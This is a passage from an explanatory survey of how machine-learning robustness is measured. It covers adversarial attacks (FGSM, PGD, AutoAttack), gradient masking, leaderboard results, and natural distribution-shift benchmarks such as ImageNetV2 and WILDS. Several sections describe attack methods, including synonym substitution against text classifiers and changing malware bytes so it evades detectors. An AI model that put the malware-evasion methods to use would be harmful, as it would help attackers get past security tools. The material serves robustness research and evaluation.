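The difference between worst-case and random changes holds for real networks, though. Goodfellow and colleagues used a generous limit of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, to attack a network that read handwritten digits, and it misread 89.4% of the attacked images. The same kind of network misread 17.9% after training partly on FGSM images, but still misread 86.2% after training on images with random changes of the same size.

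### Repeated steps: PGD

A network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one further along. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)))

The search starts at a random point in the permitted set. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss L at the current image x_t and moves every pixel value by α, which is normally smaller than ε. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel value was originally 100 and the limit is 8, a step from 107 to 109 ends at 108. The tester can repeat the search from other random starting points and keep the worst result.

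Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images. The final images differed, but their losses were similar. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

They also used PGD to train networks, by choosing the weights that minimize the average worst-case loss:

min over θ of the average of [max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

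Adversarial training generates attacks against the current network at each training step, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The most robust networks that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 all used some version of this method.

### How weak attacks overstate robustness

PGD can fail badly even when a model is easy to fool. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. As p approaches 1, the gradient of this loss approaches zero, and eventually the computer rounds it to exactly zero, so the search has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by accident by multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000, which doesn't change the predicted classes but pushes p so close to 1 that the gradient vanishes.

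This is one form of gradient masking, in which some inputs within the limit produce wrong answers but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Randomness in the model can have a similar effect. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and got past seven with attacks designed for the purpose.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is meant to catch such cases without any tuning by the tester. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

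- APGD-CE is PGD with cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss, then continues from the best image so far.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
- Square makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, only the model's scores, and stops after 5,000 queries.

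The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), solves the scaling problem by division. In its untargeted form, for a correctly classified image, it is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest class scores. Scores of 10, 6 and 2 give −4/8, or −0.5, and scores of 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000 give the same value.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 non-random models from published papers. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models, with perturbation limits of about 8/255.

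| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

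Mądry and colleagues' network lost only three points, so their original test was fair. A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would have found the level-sets network almost invulnerable. Its developers had evidently used a better attack, since they reported 43.2%. On the last model, FAB found no adversarial images, while Square, which does not use gradients, made the model misclassify about three-quarters of the images it had originally classified correctly.

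Models with random components can produce different outputs for the same image, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient calculations at each step of the attack. AutoAttack lowered one such model's robust accuracy from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%.

Testers can also underestimate a defence's robustness. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-examined an attack that had apparently reduced a defence to near-zero robustness. The attack had changed some pixel values by up to 160/255, which is 20 times the limit of 8/255. With the limit enforced, the defence still had some weaknesses but was much more robust. Many of the successful attacks on its strongest version also altered what people saw in the image, so even changes within the limit can alter the correct label.

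### RobustBench and its current leaders

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to defended models. Its organizers also invite outside testers to submit attacks tailored to a particular model, and rank models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The robust accuracy of the k-winners-take-all model in the table has since dropped to 7.4%, after testers ran the random search 30 times instead of once.

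The leading CIFAR-10 network in 2026 is still one from 2024, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading network scores 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same two leaders in June.

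MeanSparse, a modified version of the leading network, ranks second on CIFAR-10. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a tailored attack lowered its score to 73.10%. The top two scores are 0.6 points apart. With 10,000 test images, each has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so their order means little. Testing shortcuts can change scores by a similar amount. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, and its robust accuracies were about half a point above the leaderboard's.

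AutoAttack at 8/255 is still the usual test for new work on CIFAR-10. In November, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) used it to test a fast training method, which reached 50.45% accuracy under the attack with a small network.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on defences usually report the defended model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy of the same network without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), published in July, compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of matching architecture. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

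| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean cost, all matches | Mean cost, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ limit 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ limit 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ limit 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Of the 184 matches, 94 are approximations, because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact architecture. For instance, Bunzel compares the very large WideResNet-70-16 with a smaller relative. The largest drop, 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, depends most on approximations, since only ten of its 38 matches are exact.

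Even comparisons between exact matches are uncertain, because the ordinary scores come from different papers and training recipes. Bunzel gives an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 an accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench lists 94.78% for its ordinary network of that type. Some defended models also had extra training data, which probably makes the loss of accuracy from defending them look smaller than it is.

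The averages include old and weak defences, and the best models on CIFAR-10 lose much less clean accuracy. By AutoAttack score, the strongest CIFAR-10 entry in *VanillaBench* is MeanSparse, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy (before the tailored attack). Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model of any architecture. On ImageNet, the top entry has a robust accuracy of 62.12%, but the leaderboard doesn't include every strong model. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

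Whether a defense is worth the accuracy it loses on unattacked inputs depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary model fails on every attacked input, as the one on RobustBench does, and all errors are equally bad. With the CIFAR-10 averages in the first row, the defended model makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 12% of inputs, since 7.6 / (7.6 + 53.4) ≈ 0.12. The threshold is about 35% for CIFAR-100, and about 1.5% for the current CIFAR-10 leader compared with RobustBench's ordinary network. An error that an attacker chose will often do more harm than an ordinary one, which would lower all these thresholds.

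### Attacks on text and malware

Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because an attacker can't move the word "dull" 3% of the way towards another word. Even a single substitution can reverse the meaning of a review. Testers therefore require the altered text to keep its original meaning, which fits what Gilmer and colleagues call a content-preserving change.

A typical attack on a text classifier first deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the score for the correct class. Starting with the most influential word, it tries synonyms, discards any that fail automatic checks of grammar and meaning, and keeps the one that lowers that score most. It stops when the predicted class changes. For example, it might change "a dull, predictable film" to "a drab, foreseeable film". The tester may also cap the share of words that the attack can replace.

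The checks on whether an altered text keeps its meaning are the weak point, because software that learns meanings from context can rate words used in similar sentences, such as "good" and "bad", as similar in meaning. If the attack changes "not good" to "not bad" and the classifier switches from negative to positive, the classifier is right but the test records a failure. A careful tester asks people to relabel a sample of the altered texts and reports how many kept their original label.

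Malware must still run and do its harm after the attacker modifies it. Gilmer and colleagues call this a payload constraint and point out that human perception may not matter. Slightly changing every byte of a program, as FGSM does with pixels, would destroy its instructions. The attacker instead changes bytes that don't affect what the program does, such as padding at the end of the file, unused gaps between its sections, or added code that never runs. The attacker has no natural reason to keep these changes small, since the victim never looks at the bytes. A limit on the number of changes, like the one Ponte and colleagues use, mainly limits the attacker's effort.

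Gradients can guide the search even though bytes don't change smoothly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses the gradient to shortlist promising positions and byte values, then tries several candidates and keeps the best. Trying more candidates at each step helped, but only up to a point.

When a detector works from a list of features, a search may find a list that fools it even though no working app could produce that list. A common safeguard is to let the attack add features but not remove them. An app can usually request an extra permission without harm, but malware that sends text messages will stop working without permission to send them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) observes that the features of network traffic are also highly correlated. For example, average packet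 size depends on the number of packets and the total number of bytes, so an attacker can't set all three independently. A test that ignores such links counts impossible attacks and makes the detector look weaker than it is. The surest check is to build the altered program, run it in isolation and confirm that it still does what the original did.

### Do real attackers work this way?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on small changes to images doesn't correspond to any specific security problem. In one of their examples, a person illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade software that recognizes the broadcast. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will tolerate cropping, an added border, or a recording of a television screen, all of which far exceed a limit of 8/255. In other cases the attacker doesn't start from a given input, as when a spammer writes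 a new message.

Attackers may not need gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite abundant real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense* makes the same argument about network intrusion, where outsiders can't see a detector's internals and there is no concrete evidence that any intruder has used gradients. Such evidence would be hard to get, since an altered file doesn't usually show how its maker found the alteration. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise states that it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems.

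One reply is that gradients only make the search faster. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, but it assumes, without testing, that this would work in much the same way. Croce and Hein's results offer some support. All four attacks together lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by 43 points, and Square, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it by 34 on its own. But Square may need thousands of queries for one image, and it needs access to the model's scores. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that such attacks work less well against commercial cloud services than research papers suggest.

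Another reply is that the white-box test is a measurement rather than a simulation. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that an attacker with full knowledge gives the most accurate upper limit on robustness, that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy, and that well-defined limits let researchers compare results. It concedes that the purpose is long-term insight more than immediate protection. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) grants that distance limits are convenient and roughly match what people can perceive, but argues that even a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change within the limit will alter the answer, does not yet make a system secure.

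The objection seems right about high scores but mostly wrong about low ones. An attacker who may crop, re-film and also adjust pixels has all the options in the standard test and more. If that attacker knows the model, robust accuracy can't be higher than it is at 8/255, so a low score is a real warning. If the attacker knows little about the model, accuracy may fall much less than it does in the test. A high score doesn't show that the model stays accurate when images are cropped, or even under a different distance limit. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models tested under several kinds of limit.

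### Between the average and the worst case

Many systems face no attacker, and for them a single bad point among a vast number of harmless ones may not matter. Probabilistic robustness measures how common the bad points are. For an input x with correct class y, it is the probability that the model f still answers correctly after a random change δ within the limit γ:

PR(x, γ) = P(f(x + δ) = y)

Like a corruption test, a PR test uses random changes, but it draws many of them for each input, so it can also show which inputs are fragile. The tester can average PR over all inputs or calculate the share of inputs whose PR exceeds a threshold such as 99%.

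In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models this way. The table shows three versions of one network on CIFAR-10, with random changes drawn uniformly from the permitted range. *PRBench* averages PR only over images that the model classified correctly before any change, so the last two columns multiply that average by clean accuracy to estimate the share of all images the model classifies correctly under noise.

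| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PR, γ = 0.03 | PR, γ = 0.12 | Right under noise, γ = 0.03 | Right under noise, γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| With PGD | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 83.5 | 79.5 |

At a limit of 0.03 (close to 8/255), the ordinary network fails on every attacked image but withstands 97.6% of random changes, much as we would expect from the linear example.

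The last two columns cast doubt on Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and on their suggestion that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at it directly. When the random changes are small, the PGD-trained network's accuracy is about nine points lower than the ordinary network's, because it makes many more errors even on unchanged images. It is more accurate only when the noise is strong. For a system that faces mild noise and no attackers, training with random noise looks like the better choice.

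Probabilistic robustness also depends on which random changes the tester draws. With γ at 0.08, the ordinary network scored 76.2% for uniform noise but 61.9% for Gaussian noise. Even a high score doesn't rule out rare failures. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of random changes fool the model on a given image, a tester needs about 300 draws without an error. In the linear example, a tester could draw random signs for years without coming close to the combination that an attacker computes in one step.

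## What do naturally different datasets test?

A natural test set uses unmodified data from a new source, such as another hospital or country. The new source may differ from the old one in many ways at once, including some that testers would not have thought to simulate. This makes natural test sets more realistic than altered inputs, but their results are harder to explain.

### The cost of new data

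A tester who wants photographs from another country has to collect them and pay people to label them. For medical images, the labelers may have to be doctors.

The new labels also have to match the ones the model learned, and often only some do. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects, has 313 classes, but only 113 overlap with ImageNet's, so testers score ImageNet models on those 113. Even classes with the same name can follow different labeling standards, a form of concept shift that more images won't fix. For example, if doctors at one hospital record a faint shadow on an X-ray as a finding and doctors at another ignore it, a model trained at one hospital will lose accuracy at the other, even if the patients are the same.

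There are three common designs:

| Design | Examples | What changes | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original collection | ImageNetV2 | As little as possible | New labelling by the original procedure |
| Change the style or setting | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet | Drawings replace photographs, or objects appear at odd angles and in odd places | New labelling, for classes that match |
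| Split existing data by source | WILDS | Hospital, camera, region or user | The existing dataset |

### Repeating the collection: ImageNetV2

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models against the same ImageNet validation images. Some suspected that the models scored highly partly because they had been tuned to those images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

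The researchers took candidate photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet had also used, and kept to a similar upload period. Crowd workers saw grids of 48 images with the name of a class and selected the images that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original validation images, which gave the researchers selection frequencies for the old set. They then drew ten new images per class so that the new set's selection frequencies followed the old set's.

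Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the most accurate model, PNASNet, went from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 test images, chance accounts for at most about one point of the drop.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. Each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If overuse of the old set were the cause of the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most opportunity to tune them to the old images. The result is good evidence against the most worrying kind of overuse, though Recht and colleagues concede that it can't rule out a kind that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

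They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. They drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, using images that workers had selected more often. Compared with the original validation set, accuracy changed on average by −11.8 points on the matched set, −3.2 on images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and +2.1 on the images that workers selected most often. All three sets had correct labels. The rule for choosing images therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the range across all the later convolutional networks they tested.

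The researchers had matched the main set's selection frequencies to ImageNet's, but its images were still harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced this to the small number of workers per image. To use invented numbers, suppose every image is either clear, in which case 90% of people would select it, or unclear, in which case 60% would. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's images are clear but only 30% of the Flickr candidates are. With ten workers, a clear image gets exactly eight votes 19.4% of the time, and an unclear one 12.1% of the time. Among images with eight votes, 86.5% are then clear in ImageNet but only 40.7% in the Flickr pool. Matching the two groups on votes therefore leaves many more unclear images in the new set.

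Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they reweighted the new set to correct for this difference, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to an estimated 3.6, give or take 1.5. Two simpler corrections left drops of 5.7 and 4.6 points. By all three estimates, at least half of the original drop came from how the replication selected its images. The rest could be due to overuse or to other small differences between the sets.

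### Changing the style or setting

ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings for all 1,000. Both test whether a model that learned from photographs can recognize an object by its shape when the usual colours and textures are missing. For ObjectNet, people followed instructions to photograph objects in their own homes against specified backgrounds and from specified angles, so a chair might be lying on its back in a bathroom. These instructions break the usual link between an object and its surroundings, which makes ObjectNet closer to a controlled experiment than most natural sets.

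Whether such sets are out of distribution depends on the model's training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that testers designed them to be entirely new in style to models trained on ImageNet, but web-scale training data covers many styles. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the groups of images in several standard benchmarks are poorly separated, and suggests these benchmarks are too easy for large models.

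### Splitting real data: WILDS

Splitting an existing dataset by source takes the least work because the data is already labelled, but it requires a record of where each example came from. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten such datasets in *WILDS*, including tissue slides, camera-trap photographs, satellite images, product reviews and computer code. Each example has an input, a correct answer and a domain, such as the hospital or the camera.

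WILDS includes two types of split. In domain generalization, the test domains do not appear in training, and the score is usually the average over the test data. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training but in different proportions, and the score is usually the accuracy on the worst domain.

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift caused a large drop in performance. They also list shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition in driving scenes across locations and classification of Yelp reviews across users and years. Because of this selection, the average drop on WILDS does not indicate how much accuracy a model will lose at a typical new site.

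In Camelyon17, one of the medical datasets in WILDS, a model must classify whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), the split has 302,436 training patches from three hospitals, 34,904 validation patches from a fourth and 85,054 test patches from a fifth. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue and scan the slides.

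Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many networks on this task. Models with about 95% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals scored from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new hospital. Accuracies still varied widely after the researchers averaged ten training runs for each type of model. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) only narrowed the range. Held-out accuracy would therefore be almost no help to a hospital choosing among these models.

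*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) describes methods that adjust a trained model using unlabelled data from the new source. They improved accuracy on Camelyon17 but not on the satellite images in WILDS. The paper's hypothesis is that these methods work when a shift is systematic, as when all the test images come from one new hospital, and fail when the test data mixes many domains. This fits the idea that a consistent difference in staining or scanning causes much of the drop in accuracy on Camelyon17. But the standard test set contains only one hospital, so it can't show much about how accuracy would vary across many others.

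### Accuracy on the line

On most of the shifts that Miller and colleagues studied, a model's accuracy on held-out in-distribution (ID) data predicted its accuracy on shifted data very well, but Camelyon17 was an exception. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, tested each on both kinds of data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. On most shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line but not off it.

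The table shows some of the fits. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
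| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

Miller and colleagues list all of these as precise trends, but "precise" overstates the last one, where the fitted line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

They fitted the lines on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Ordinary percentages can't keep following a straight line near 0 and 100 because they can't go past those limits.

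Recht and colleagues had already suggested why a line might appear. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a model with skill s classifies it correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). The model's accuracy on the whole test set then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

A second test set has its own μ and σ, but the model keeps the same s. On the probit scale, accuracy on each set is therefore a linear function of s, so plotting accuracy on one set against accuracy on the other gives a straight line. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. Its main assumption is that a single number describes how good a model is. That assumption fails if some models rely on colour, others rely on shape, and the new data changes only the colours.

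Miller and colleagues derive a similar line from a different model, in which the data shifts in a random direction independent of the classifiers. Classifiers can deviate from this line if an adversary picks the direction after seeing them, or if pretraining data contained information about the shift.

### Effective robustness

If better models do better everywhere, a high score under shift may only reflect high accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues therefore introduced effective robustness, which subtracts the score that the line predicts:

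effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ID accuracy)

β is the line fitted to ordinary models, which are trained only on the ID data. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues give this line, in percentages, as 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2. A model with 76.0% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore score 1.11 × 76.0 − 20.2, or 64.2%, on ImageNetV2. If it actually scores 70.0%, its effective robustness is 5.8 points. The table compares this hypothetical model with four that they tested.

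| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 76.0 | 70.0 | 64.2 | +5.8 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | +0.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | +1.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | +5.3 |

The invented model has much more effective robustness than PNASNet but is less accurate on the new images, so PNASNet is the better choice for deployment. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers, who want to know whether a training method does anything beyond raising accuracy in general.

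The 5.3 points for Fisher vectors in the last row are misleading because of the choice of scale. Fisher vectors predate the dominance of deep networks, and nobody thinks they are unusually robust. The line in plain percentages fits badly at low accuracies. A probit line through AlexNet and PNASNet predicts 25.3% for Fisher vectors, which makes their effective robustness −1.2 points.

A model can also score above the line because it has not specialized in the ID data. Miller and colleagues used networks trained only on ImageNet to classify images from CIFAR-10 and its repeat collections into the CIFAR-10 classes. The networks' accuracies on the original and the repeats were closer together than the line predicts. Accuracy was still somewhat lower on the repeats, so those images are probably harder as well as different.

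Testers can sometimes use the line to estimate accuracy on new data without labelling it. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) builds on an earlier finding about agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer. When ID and shifted accuracy follow a line, ID and shifted agreement follow a line with the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so the tester can fit the agreement line on unlabelled data and use it to convert each model's ID accuracy into an estimate for the new source. When the accuracies do not follow a line, the agreements don't either, so a poor fit suggests that the estimate is unreliable.

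### Where the line fails

Some researchers interpreted the line to mean that developers could improve robustness just by improving ordinary accuracy, and that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a pattern that helps on the training data but fails elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, and then labels any animal on grass a cow.

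The line relating ID accuracy to accuracy under shift can also slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this with handwritten digits whose colour hints at the correct label. Some of the training labels were wrong, while the shifted test set had correct labels but a weaker link between colour and digit. Among models that fitted the noisy training data completely, those with higher ID accuracy did worse under shift. The usual upward slope returned when the training labels were clean or training was stopped early. The paper also reports a downward slope on satellite images. Label errors are common in real datasets, so this combination is plausible in practice.

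Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark can reveal a harmful shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in its test data. In that case, models that rely on the shortcut should gain accuracy on ID data and lose it under shift, so plotting one accuracy against the other should not give a strong upward line. Most leading benchmarks do give one, and the researchers conclude that these are badly specified for testing whether models avoid shortcuts. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break an established correlation.

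This criticism is narrower than the title suggests. A benchmark with a clean line may still fairly measure how much accuracy a model loses at a new site, even if it is useless for comparing methods that remove shortcuts. ImageNetV2, for example, was not designed to break any particular shortcut.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested whether existing benchmarks contain failures of this type that the average hides. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the test set on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They used one group of models to find the subset and a separate group to measure the correlation. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation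 of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test set | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camera traps at a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, for models trained on other styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

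For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images. The upward trend must therefore come from the other 23%, on which better models are much more accurate. Choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy would raise average accuracy at the new hospital but tend to lower it on most of the images.

The paper's checks partly address the concern that a search through so many possible subsets will always find something. Random subsets kept the upward trend, and the most frequently misclassified examples showed almost no correlation, so OODSelect isn't just selecting hard or mislabelled images. The result also held, though more weakly, when the two groups of models had different architectures.

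It is less clear what the selected patients have in common. A label for miscellaneous pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) applied to 68% of them and 61% of the full test set, a difference too small for a hospital to use. When the researchers tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets, the correlations on the selected examples were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They don't count this as robustness, because the models may have already seen all of the data or none of it.

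Which training methods appear to help also depends on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the scores of methods designed to remove shortcuts. The scores were only mildly correlated between two popular benchmarks and negatively correlated between another pair, and there were similar disagreements within WILDS. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, which draws sets of unusual examples from existing datasets, reports that different ways of defining "unusual" can lead to different conclusions.

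### Which change caused the drop?

FMoW, the satellite image dataset in WILDS, shows how hard it is to explain a gap in accuracy between regions. The model has to identify land use, such as a school or a shopping centre. Koh and colleagues report an accuracy of 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, so buildings and cameras may have changed. Schools may also look different in the two regions, and the regions may supply different amounts of training data. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that class frequencies also differ between African and other regions. Any mixture of these differences could cause the 22.5-point gap, and each would need a different remedy.

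A tester can rule out some causes with further comparisons. Reweighting the African results to the class frequencies of the Americas would remove the effect of label shift. Testing on African images from before 2013 would show how much of the gap already existed. A second model trained on many recent African images would show whether the task is harder in Africa. All of these need more labelled data, which is the expensive part of natural testing.

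Another approach is to split existing data along one property at a time. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (August 2026), Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues did this for models that predict where road users will go next. They ranked or grouped about 45,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset by one property, held out about 15% at the extreme for testing, and trained on the rest. The table gives the average change across five models, relative to validation scenes that resemble the training data. Position error is the distance between a road user's actual final position and the nearest of six predictions. A collision means that a predicted path comes within 25 cm of another road user's actual path.

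| Test set | Held-out scenes | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | A random sample | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | Those with the most irrelevant road users, whom the testers then delete | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | Those with the highest safety-relevance scores | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | Those with the most distinctive road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

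Only two of the three shifted sets are natural, meaning that their data is unmodified. In the third, BackgroundAgents, the testers remove every road user that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the car's decisions. Ideally this would leave the prediction unchanged, but it edits the input by a fixed rule, as a corruption test does. It also combines two changes, since the scenes were unusually crowded before the deletions. The collision rate is probably lower because there are fewer road users left to hit.

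The Environments set is natural but in some ways easier than the training data, because its scenes are mostly long, straight roads with few junctions. The simplest of the five models, which sees neither the map nor other traffic, had a position error about 5% lower there than on its validation scenes. The other four did worse there, so an unfamiliar layout can reduce accuracy even when the driving is simpler.

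EgoSafeShift has a different problem, because holding out the most safety-relevant scenes leaves an unusually easy validation set. The position error of Wayformer, the most accurate model, rose from 2.11 metres on validation scenes to 2.36 on the held-out ones. Under the random split, its test error was 2.33 metres. Some of the rise therefore probably comes from comparing hard scenes with easy ones, and would appear even if the model had trained on both. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, a tester would have to train a second model on a sample that includes such scenes and test both models on the same held-out set. Repeating the training would also help. Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per split and attribute all the differences to the shift, but on Camelyon17, models with the same held-out accuracy differed by as much as 45 points at the new hospital.

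## What does later data test?

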